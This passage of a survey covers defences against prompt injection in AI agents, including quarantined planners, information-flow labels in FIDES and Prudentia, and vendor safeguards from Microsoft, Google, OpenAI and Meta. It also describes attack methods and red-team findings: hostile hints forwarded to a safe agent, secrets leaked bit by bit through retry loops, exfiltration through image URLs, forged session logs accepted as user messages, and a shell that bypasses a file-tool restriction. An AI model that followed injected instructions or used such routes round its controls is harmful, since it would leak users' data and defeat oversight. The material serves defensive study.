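The same research group later allowed a little free text. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) first tested a bug-fixing agent that received no communication from the quarantined side, and it fixed none of 232 bugs. In their own design, an *explore agent* reads the bug report and follows the work of a *safe agent*, which makes the changes. Before each step, the explore agent can send a hint of up to 100 characters. With these hints, the safe agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs at roughly twice the cost of an undefended agent, which fixed 61.2%.

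This design gives up the guarantee. Hu and colleagues rely on the observation that attacks on the strongest models tend to need long texts, so a short hint leaves little room for one. They also screen each hint with an injection detector. A standard attack succeeded 97.0% of the time against the undefended agent and never against theirs. They then wrote a stronger attack that made the explore agent forward a hostile hint, and 11 of 232 attempts (4.7%) succeeded. None of the 11 worked again when repeated five times each, so chance played a large part, but an attacker who can file many bug reports gets many chances. Because free text crosses the boundary, security again depends partly on how well a model resists manipulation.

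### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to all these designs is that many useful tasks require an agent to act on what it reads. Willison's proposal opens with a user who wants the action items from a colleague's email added to her to-do list. The dual-model design can do this because the quarantined model extracts the items and the controller stores them without the planner reading them. If the user instead wants the assistant to carry out the items, the planner has to know what they are. The email then becomes a source of instructions, which the design is meant to prevent.

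Instructions in outside text are often helpful. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of agents in changing environments, gives the example of a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. An agent that had fixed its plan before seeing the page might not be able to continue. *AgentDyn* also argues that earlier tests have hidden this drawback. Only six of the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for attacks on agents with tools, require the agent to change its plan, so a defence that holds the agent to its first plan can score well. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that such benchmarks can create a false sense of both security and usefulness.

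*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of CaMeL and of FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues that builds on the dual-model proposal. Both systems build the division between the two models into their architecture, which Garby and colleagues consider a rigid design choice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept the objection. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent secure with current models, so they ask which useful agents developers can secure today. They propose building agents for particular applications, with limits that suit the job. A résumé screener never needs to follow instructions in a résumé, so the employer loses little from a design that makes this impossible. They argue that even an email and calendar assistant should rarely let outside text determine which actions it takes or in what order.

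Piet and colleagues tried to measure how many tasks would fit such limits. They classified the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites:

- 81% needed only a fixed program that calls no model while it runs, such as one that puts the highest-rated headphones under $200 in a basket.
- 19% also needed a quarantined model to interpret text, for example to find the customers who were dissatisfied with a product.
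- None needed a new plan based on what the agent read.

These are judgements by six annotators about what a program could do, not results from a working agent. They also assume that every website offers a complete and trustworthy set of functions for programs to call. The existing functions on WebArena's forum site are enough for only a third of its tasks. Each WebArena task also comes with an automatic check of the outcome, which probably favours requests whose outcome is clear from the start. The zero may therefore reflect the design of WebArena more than what people want from agents.

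Some of the same researchers then built such an agent, called Baya. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, describe how it works:

1. Before any task begins, the developers write a set of functions for each website by hand. Where the site has no suitable function, they write a script that operates its pages.
2. For each request, a coding agent with no access to the live website writes a Python program that uses these functions, and tests it on simulated responses.
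3. A separate process runs the program on the real site. The program can call a model to interpret text, but that model can only return data.
4. If the program fails, the coding agent receives an error message and can revise the program, up to three times.

The last step sends information from the live site back to the planner, so it could also let an attack in. Baya therefore passes on only diagnostic messages from its own trusted functions, such as a notice that a required field is missing. These messages must not include anything the website's users have written. A function that repeated a product review in its error message would break the protection, and Chow and colleagues assume that no function does this.

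They compared Baya with ordinary agents, which choose each action after reading the current page. One of these agents could also call the same functions as Baya. The first column covers 581 WebArena tasks, and the second covers 84 attack scenarios from WASP, a separate security benchmark.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s |
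| Ordinary agent with browser and functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s |
| Ordinary agent with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s |

Baya took nearly four times as long as the ordinary agent with the same functions, but it completed more tasks. So fixing the plan in advance need not make an agent less capable on tasks whose steps follow from the request. The attack results cover only hijacking, because Chow and colleagues leave outcome manipulation out of scope. They also say that Baya cannot handle a request such as finding an email from the user's boss and doing whatever it says.

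The case for specialised agents is strongest where a company knows its tasks in advance and can pay someone to write the functions, as in customer service. It is weaker for coding and personal assistants, which people use partly because they cannot list the steps themselves. In Jacob and colleagues' experiment, the bug-fixing agent was designed for a single job and still succeeded a third less often. Piet and colleagues accept that some tasks need an agent that replans as it reads, and would use such agents only for those tasks.

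Those tasks also seem to be the hardest to protect by other means. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks to test defences, sorted *AgentDyn*'s tasks by how much the user's request left open. In the coding and shopping tasks, attacks succeeded at most 25.4% of the time under any defence when the request specified everything, but up to 77.8% of the time when the choice of action depended on what the agent would read. A third group, everyday tasks, did not show this pattern, possibly because the agent made similar tool calls however precise the request was.

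## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner stops a stranger's email from choosing which tools run, but the assistant may still send private data to the wrong person. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a case with no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to handle unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not yet allowed to see them. The assistant may include Priya's figures in its reply to Marco.

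Each permission in this case is reasonable. Alex may read both emails and may write to Marco, so a policy that checks reading and sending separately would allow both. Removing either permission would stop the assistant from doing its job. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this kind of access control to a gate, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource but not how it uses the data afterwards.

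*Information-flow control* attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label over to anything derived from it, and checks the label before the data leaves. For example, only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply that the model writes after reading both may therefore go only to Alex, the one person allowed to read both. If the reply is addressed to Marco, the system blocks it or asks Alex whether to send it. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the system could send the reply without asking.

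The same rule would block a reply to Marco that did not mention sales, because the software cannot determine which email the model drew on. Much of the work on these systems goes into reducing such unnecessary refusals.

### Labels and how they combine

An *integrity label* records whether data comes from a source the system trusts. The simplest version has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). A *confidentiality label* records who may read the data, either as a choice between public and secret or as a set of permitted readers. *SPA* (2026) applies these labels to agents that keep working across many requests. It traces confidentiality labels to Bell–LaPadula, an older security model in which secrets must not reach people without authorization, and integrity labels to Biba, another older model in which untrusted data must not influence actions that require trusted inputs.

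When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label on each count. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, while B, C and D may read another. A may not read the second document and D may not read the first, so a passage based on both may go only to B and C:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

For integrity, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A system can also record the set of people who could have written each piece of data, and take the union of those sets when it combines the data. If A, B and C could edit one document and B, C and D could edit another, any of the four could have influenced a result derived from both.

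Written as a pair of integrity and permitted readers, the rule is:

(i₁, S₁) ⊔ (i₂, S₂) = (i, S₁ ∩ S₂), where i is T only if i₁ and i₂ are both T

The symbol ⊔ stands for the *join*, the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both originals. A set of labels with such an ordering and a join for every pair is, for this purpose, a *lattice*. (Mathematicians also require a second operation, which these systems do not need.)

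A model's output normally gets the join of the labels on everything in its input, because nobody has a reliable way to trace which parts of the input the model used. This is cautious, since the output may depend on only one sentence of the input.

### How FIDES works

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these rules into a planner called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) in May 2025. FIDES labels the planner's context with the join of the labels on everything the planner has read. In a simple agent that does this, the first email from a stranger makes the whole context untrusted, and the agent can no longer take any action that requires trust. FIDES avoids this by hiding from the planner any data that would make the context's label stricter.

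1. **Label the result.** When a tool returns data, software around the tool labels each field. In an email, for example, the sender's address may be trusted if the mail server has authenticated it, while the body is untrusted.
2. **Hide what would taint the context.** FIDES compares each field's label with the context's. If the field's label is no stricter, the planner sees the field. Otherwise FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the context's label does not change.
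3. **Query the hidden data.** The planner can send a question and a list of variables to a quarantined model. It can also specify an output type, such as true or false. The software then restricts which tokens the quarantined model can produce, so the answer must fit the type. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of its sources and with its type.
4. **Inspect if necessary.** If the planner cannot choose its next step without reading a variable, it can request the contents. The context then takes on the variable's label, which may rule out some later calls.
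5. **Check the call.** When the planner requests a tool call, FIDES replaces the variable names with their contents. Each argument keeps its own label. FIDES checks these labels and the label of the call itself against the policy before the tool runs.

Willison's dual-model design hides every tool result from the planner. FIDES hides only the parts that would tighten the context's label. The planner can still read those parts, but doing so tightens the label.

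The output types help when an agent has to act on what it reads. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check her latest emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a request and reads its true-or-false answer. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading it. The true-or-false answer is still untrusted, but a policy can allow the planner to use it because it gives an attacker only one bit of influence. That bit is still enough to make the assistant create an event when nobody requested a meeting.

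### The two policies

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies. In the first, ℓ is the label of the tool call, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of its arguments.

The **trusted action** rule allows a consequential call only if ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (T, any readers), which means that nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make the call or any of its arguments.

Under the **permitted flow** rule, a call may send data with the label (any integrity, S) to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, meaning that everyone who would receive the data must already have permission to read it.

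The second policy does not stop prompt injection by itself. A stranger's text could still make the assistant send an unwanted message, but only to people who are allowed to read its contents. The first policy is not enough to protect secrets, since a model can leak them by mistake even when its context contains no untrusted text.

A developer can require both policies or accept a call that satisfies either one. The second option allows *declassification*, the release of data to someone outside its set of readers, but only when no untrusted text influenced the decision. Security researchers call this *robust declassification*. Costa and colleagues reason that a release in a trusted context is probably what the user wanted. That may be wrong when the model makes a mistake without any attack. If Alex's company treated all mail between employees as trusted, a system that accepted either policy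 would let Priya's figures go to Marco.

### Three emails and a summary

Suppose a user asks her assistant to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to her boss. The bodies of all three are untrusted. Her boss received all three emails, a colleague also received the first, and a supplier also received the third.

| Step | Data | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Her message | (T, everyone) |
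| The mail tool returns three emails, which FIDES hides | Email 1 | (U, {user, boss, colleague}) |
| | Email 2 | (U, {user, boss}) |
| | Email 3 | (U, {user, boss, supplier}) |
| The quarantined model writes a summary | Summary | (U, {user, boss}) |
| The planner requests a message to the boss | The call and the recipient | (T, everyone) |
| | The message body | (U, {user, boss}) |

The context's label stays at (T, everyone) because the planner has read only the user's request and the names of variables. The call satisfies the permitted-flow policy because the boss is a permitted reader of the summary. Sending the summary to the colleague would violate the policy, because the colleague received only the first email.

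The trusted-action policy above would refuse the call because the message body is untrusted. In their tests, Costa and colleagues therefore checked only the call's label, not its arguments. That version lets the summary through, though a hostile email can still falsify the summary. The summary is still labeled untrusted, so the software could display a warning or block it. The schedule assistant could use the same label to warn the boss that outsiders may have influenced the schedule.

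An agent that read the emails directly would have an untrusted context by the time it requested the message. The trusted-action policy would then block the call even if all three emails were harmless.

### Tests on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. They paired each task with every attacker goal from the same environment and used an attack designed for an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. They ran the tests on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. "Basic" in the table is an ordinary agent that puts every tool result into its context. The completion figures come from tests without attacks and are averaged over the four environments.

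| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Enforcing the policies stopped every injection in the benchmark for both the basic agent and FIDES. Without enforcement, hiding data in variables prevented most attacks but not all, because the planner could still read a variable and follow the instructions in it.

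The zeros exclude three successes that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and did not count them as real injections. In some of these cases, the benchmark had counted a call that the policy blocked. In others, the attack had only changed the assistant's text, for example by making it praise a particular place to visit. Costa and colleagues had also labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use. With labels that complete, the design should stop these attacks, so the test mainly shows that the software enforced its rules correctly.

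Under the same policies, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o, and about 16 points more with o1. Both completed far fewer tasks than an agent without policies. With GPT-4o, the basic agent's completion rate dropped most in banking, from 98.8% to 37.5%, and in Slack, from 93.3% to 20.0%. Travel was an exception. The basic agent lost nothing there because many of the tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaked, while GPT-4o often failed to use FIDES's variables correctly.

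Some of the failures were intended. In several banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, but the policy bars the planner from scheduling a payment after it has read the file. In another task, the user wanted her password changed if a transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see the trusted amounts and dates but not the untrusted descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password, which the policy allowed because the context was still trusted.

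GPT-4o and o1 are now old models, so these scores are more useful for comparing the designs than for judging what an agent could do today.

### Planning with fewer approvals

When a policy blocks a call, the system can ask the user for approval instead of ending the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier tests made information-flow control look worse than it is because they compared a protected agent that could never ask for approval with an unprotected agent that could do anything. Coding agents and similar products often ask before consequential actions. A system with labels can skip the question when it can show that a call complies with the policy.

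The paper, from February 2026, introduces two measures. The first is the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes. The second is the share of tasks it completes with no more than *k* approvals each. When *k* is zero, this is the share of tasks the agent can finish without asking for approval.

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. FIDES does not show its planner the policies, so the planner may inadvertently block its next step by reading a variable. Prudentia shows its planner the policy on each tool and the label of the planner's own context. Before the planner reads a hidden variable, it is supposed to explain why the read is necessary and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

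Prudentia can also ask the user for an *endorsement*, which marks untrusted data as trusted. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items that each require a consequential call. The user would have to approve all ten calls if the planner read the email without an endorsement, but only has to answer one question if she endorses the email first. The planner can skip the endorsement and accept an untrusted context when it predicts that no consequential calls will follow.

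The table gives results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, averaged over five runs. The two basic agents completed the same tasks, but the first asked about every consequential call, while the second asked only about calls that failed a policy check.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
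| Basic, with labels and policies | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. But the benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without help (42.5% against 50.3%). It also cost roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much to run.

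These tests had no human participants. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a user would approve legitimate calls and stop harmful ones. Fewer approval requests may reduce approval fatigue, but each endorsement carries more risk than a single approval. A user who endorses a hostile email by mistake gives the sender's instructions the same standing as her own for the rest of the task.

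### What the choice of actions reveals

The guarantee behind FIDES is a property called *explicit secrecy*. Take two versions of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, so that an outside observer cannot tell them apart. Let g be the combined effect of the steps the agent actually took. Explicit secrecy requires that applying the same steps to both versions leaves them looking the same to the observer:

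if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

Here =ₗ means "identical in everything public". The definition holds the steps fixed, so it does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose a user asks her assistant to post a prewritten public notice only if her private diary contains a hospital appointment. The notice includes nothing from the diary, so posting it satisfies explicit secrecy. But anyone who knows the instruction and sees the notice can infer that she has an appointment. The definition also does not cover side channels such as timing and the size of network messages.

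A stronger property, *noninterference*, requires that secrets have no effect on what an outsider can observe, including through the agent's decisions. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because after reading a secret an agent could make almost no calls with publicly visible effects. TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, is limited to explicit secrecy for the same reason.

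Garby and colleagues show that a stronger guarantee may be more practical than that suggests. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in their small programming language, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proof by computer. Information can still leak through whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent enforced its rules throughout and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Banking is only one of the benchmark's four environments, so the agent may not do as well in the others.

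They also found two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. First, CaMeL updates labels only on the branch of a program that runs, but the branch that does not run can also reveal something. Second, an ordinary retry loop around the tracked program can leak a whole secret one bit at a time, because each attempt can reveal whether the policy blocked it. Garby and colleagues raise a related objection to FIDES's option to accept true-or-false answers. They argue that when such a value passes the policy, an auditor cannot tell whether it was a harmless exception or a leak.

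### Labels that spread

Because joins only make labels stricter, restrictions accumulate as an agent works. After enough steps, nearly everything it holds may be labeled untrusted and readable by almost nobody, and the policy then blocks most of its calls. Researchers call this *label creep* or *label explosion*. Persistent memory makes the problem worse, since labels can carry over from one task to the next.

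Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far the arrangement of a group of agents can slow the spread. Their simulation contains no language model. It generates random tasks, usually of 20 tool calls, divides the calls among the agents, and counts the share of calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one. The results, published in November 2026, suggest three ways to reduce that share:

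- Let agents communicate directly. When messages pass through a central coordinator, the coordinator picks up every label and passes it on. With four sensitive calls per task, this arrangement affected about 5 percentage points more calls than an ideal network.
- Use more agents, so that each has a separate context. In the best-connected networks, however, the number of links to monitor grows with roughly the square of the number of agents.
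- Give the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as one that handles all the banking.

Sensitive labels spread even in the ideal network, where agents communicate only when the task requires it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot solve the problem. But this spread follows partly from their assumptions, since the simulated agents never forget a label and cannot remove one. The size of the effects in real agents is also unknown.

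Another approach is to track influence more precisely. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and others that looks for the parts of the input that affected a response. It then regenerates the response from those parts alone, so the new response needs only their labels. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled token influenced the output. In one version, a language model then decides whether that influence is harmful, because a task may legitimately depend on untrusted text. Such a system would block fewer harmless calls, but a model that makes the final decision has the same weaknesses as any other guard model.

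Designers also have to choose how much text each label covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that conventional programs have variables and files to label, while a model's stream of tokens has no such units. Practical compromises include labelling each message separately and labelling web text by the site it came from.

### Who may authorize an exception

If labels only become stricter, they eventually block useful work unless someone relaxes them. The user may want to show her boss an email that the boss did not receive, which requires declassification, or have the agent follow a stranger's installation guide, which requires endorsement. The system cannot leave either decision to the model, because an attacker might manipulate it.

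*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, cites a scheme that classifies declassification rules by what information they release, who may release it, where and when. Each of the system's own exceptions allows a single release and is valid only for a particular sender, recipient and message, and for the versions of the source data that went into that message. The system cannot control what the recipient does with the message afterwards.

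Microsoft gives a sample policy for messages to a group channel. The policy allows a message if no untrusted data has influenced the call to send it. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may read the contents. If some may not, the user decides whether to send it and sees a list of the people who would gain access.

Prudentia lets the user endorse data but not declassify it in advance. Kolluri and colleagues reason that the decision to release private data depends heavily on the situation, so the user should make it separately for each call. A user might be happy to share her address with a delivery company but not with a stranger who emailed her.

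Digital signatures could justify some exceptions automatically. For instance, an agent might follow documentation that its publisher has signed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that a signature proves where the text came from, but not that it is safe or correct, so a policy still has to authorize the exception.

### When the labels are wrong

The policy check relies entirely on the labels. If a web page carries a "trusted" label by mistake, FIDES lets the page's instructions determine what the agent does, and every check passes. The labels and the software that assigns and combines them are therefore part of the trusted computing base.

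Much of the data agents handle has no label, so developers have to infer one. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. They mention that a system could upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection detector has cleared it, but warn against relying too heavily on such methods. A hostile document that got past the detector would then count as trusted.

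Default labels also matter. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers, which treats data from unlabelled tools as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label a mail tool would therefore lose protection against both injection and leaks from that tool, with no error to reveal the mistake. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more legitimate calls until someone had labelled every tool.

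A simple labelling rule can mislabel data even when a developer applies it correctly. Microsoft's labels for the code-hosting site GitHub mark content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. If an employee copies a stranger's bug report into a private repository, the stranger's text is labelled as trusted.

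## How shipped products and official guidance combine these measures

Companies that sell agents use several of these measures at once, because none stops every attack. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) divides the company's measures into deterministic and probabilistic defences. A *deterministic* defence, such as blocking all email to strangers, guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model outputs. A *probabilistic* defence, such as training a model to ignore strangers' instructions, makes attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some.

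### Microsoft's defences against indirect injection

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but knows of no deterministic way to detect an injection. It therefore uses probabilistic methods to keep hostile text from influencing the model, and fixed rules mainly to limit the harm when those methods fail.

One probabilistic method, *spotlighting*, alters outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The software can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode all of it in a form the model can still read. In each case, the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the altered text. A classifier called Prompt Shields also checks outside text for signs of an attack.

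Fixed rules limit what a successful prompt injection can achieve. Administrators can stop Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels. After an outside researcher showed that image URLs could leak data, Microsoft blocked that method and similar ones, including some untrusted links. Where neither detection nor a rule is enough, Microsoft leaves the decision to the user. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it.

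Microsoft expects some injections to get past its detectors. It also describes how information can leak when an attacker can observe which tools an agent calls. A ban on images and links would not prevent this leak.

Microsoft's agents can now do more on their own. In a June post, Microsoft (2026) says Microsoft 365 Copilot can draft and send email and update calendar entries. In another post that month, Microsoft gives developers the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can cause anything that a user's request can. Developers can now add FIDES's labels to their own agents, but Microsoft says most agents in production rely on either a defensive system prompt or a hand-written allowlist.

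Microsoft's developer guide *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* also recommends combining many layers of defense. Neither this guide nor the 2025 account reports how many attacks get through all the layers together.

### Google's agent in Chrome

The agent in Google's Chrome browser can read pages, click and type on websites where the user is logged in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls the agent's planner "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it reads web pages to choose its next step. Google uses spotlighting and trains the model on known attacks, but it also puts checks outside the planner.

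A separate model, the *User Alignment Critic*, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. After a veto, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Google based the critic partly on Willison's dual-model pattern. Unlike Willison's controller, the critic has to judge whether an action suits the task. Parker claims only that a web page cannot corrupt the critic directly. The page can still influence the planner, which proposes the actions that the critic judges.

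Chrome's design also extends its separation of websites to the agent. For each task, the browser keeps a list of sites the agent may only read and a list of sites where it may also click and type. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might read the recipe site and fill a basket on a supermarket's site, but it could not open the user's banking site. The browser hides content from the agent if it comes from a site on neither list, even if it is an advertisement inside a permitted page. Data from the permitted sites can go only to sites where the agent may act.

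The browser enforces the lists, but a model helps decide what goes on them. Other steps also mix fixed rules with judgement:

| Step | What decides |
|---|---|
| Showing the model content from a site | The lists for the task |
| Going to a site that is not yet on a list | A variant of the critic |
| Opening an address that the model wrote | A fixed rule that allows only known, public addresses |
| Going to a banking or medical site | A fixed list of sensitive sites, then the user |
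| Buying something or sending a message | A classifier, then the user |
| Acting on a page that may contain an injection | A classifier |

Parker acknowledges the injection classifier cannot catch everything, and says only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or message. The first version was also simpler than the design, because it tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

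*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same architecture, with additional controls for companies. A company's rules against data leaks now apply to agents as well as employees, and an agent cannot reach data that its user isn't allowed to access. The access rule does little against injection, because an attacker who hijacks an agent usually wants data that the user *can* access. Berschadski does not say whether Chrome has added the read-only list. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break these boundaries, but neither account gives a success rate for attacks.

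### OpenAI's link checks and Lockdown Mode

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) calls the agent in the Atlas browser "a higher-value target" for attackers. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie, so its software caps the refunds. OpenAI finds this comparison useful because the most effective attacks increasingly resemble ordinary office requests. One such email from 2025 worked in half of the tests. To block such an email, a filter would have to recognise the lie, often without knowing the context.

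According to OpenAI, most known attempts to make ChatGPT send out private information fail because its safety training makes it refuse. For the rest, a safeguard called Safe Url looks for requests that would pass information from the conversation to a third party. When it finds one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request and instructs the model to try another way to complete the task.

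OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the fixed rule used to check web addresses. An agent may load an address automatically only if a separate web crawler has already found that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so the addresses it finds are unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the crawler has not found the address, the agent has to try another site or the user has to approve the request.

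OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because such sites can forward a request elsewhere, and the warnings from a strict list could cause approval fatigue. The address check prevents only leaks through the address itself, so a page that passes may still contain false information or hostile instructions.

Lockdown Mode goes further by removing features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so a browsing request cannot carry data to an attacker's server. It also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. These restrictions are fixed rules, but they remove much of what makes an agent useful. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most people.

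Connected apps are harder to restrict because some organisations depend on them. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the mode blocks live access to outside services on personal accounts when that access conflicts with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. Reading from a trusted app can expose private data to the model, but writing to a place an attacker can see could leak that data.

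Lockdown Mode does not stop hostile text in an uploaded file from causing a wrong answer. OpenAI acknowledges that data may still leak through enabled apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users can turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that, outside the mode, the company puts a warning on some network features whose risks the industry has not fully addressed and lets users decide whether to accept the risk.

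### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a design rule to follow until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

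An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule draws on Willison's three-part combination but also counts the ability to change things, so it covers an agent that an attacker could use to delete files.

The schedule assistant has all three properties, and its developer could restrict any of them:

- To restrict A, the assistant could ignore calendar entries from strangers. The hostile invitation would never reach the model, but the schedule would also omit genuine meetings that outsiders had arranged.
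- Without B, the assistant could not read the user's calendar, so it could not do the task.
- To restrict C, the assistant could email only the boss, or wait for the user to approve each message. Meta accepts either restriction. The outsider could no longer steal the user's mail, but the boss could still receive a false meeting time.

An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For instance, it could research a question on the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before accessing the company's internal systems. An attacker's text might still be in the context, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

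Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts supports this objection. Meta itself says a compliant design can fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. It also concedes that approval does not suit agents that work in the background. It is researching models that could supervise these agents instead, which would make the rule depend on a model's judgement again.

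The rule is also easy to overstate. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels any pair of properties "Safe". But Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences of injection, and warns that it does not cover spam, misinformation or an agent's own mistakes. An agent with properties A and C but no access to private data could still post a stranger's false claims on a public website.

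### Agents compared with operating systems

Makers document how their products should work, but outside tests can show whether the protections hold. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents against 16 attacks. They treated the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The last column below leaves out attacks that did not apply to the agent in question.

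| Agent | Main protections | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | No sandbox by default | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Sandbox for tools it calls directly, list of approved web addresses | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | Small core program, optional sandbox (on for the test) | 7 of 15 |
| NemoClaw | Sandbox around the whole agent, network filtering | 11 of 16 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. One let a user obtain another user's data, and the other made the agent send a message to someone it had no permission to contact. Partial protections often left another route open. IronClaw, for example, limited its sandboxed tools to a list of approved addresses, but the researchers could still make it fetch an address of their choice.

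None of the four agents deliberately isolated the contexts of successive tool calls. Sometimes an agent removed earlier results as a side effect of summarising a long conversation, but no policy required this. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each call only the data it needs, with explicit channels for its input and output.

The table probably overstates the risk for someone using a stronger model. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the OpenClaw attacks with GPT-5.5, without adapting them, only five of the 16 succeeded. Six of the 12 attacks on IronClaw still worked with GPT-5.5.

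Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled. *Ring-0 by Default*, the October 2026 paper that found Claude Code's shell could bypass a restriction on its file tool, covers that group. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents. Eleven worked essentially the same way, and 65 were missing.

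One paper concludes that most existing defences deal with either isolation or the supply chain (vetting plugins and other outside components). Fewer deal with identity and privileges. The paper also reports few protections inside agents, such as limits on resource use, ways to undo a half-finished change, or logs that the agent cannot rewrite. In one experiment, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user, because none checked whether the record had been altered.

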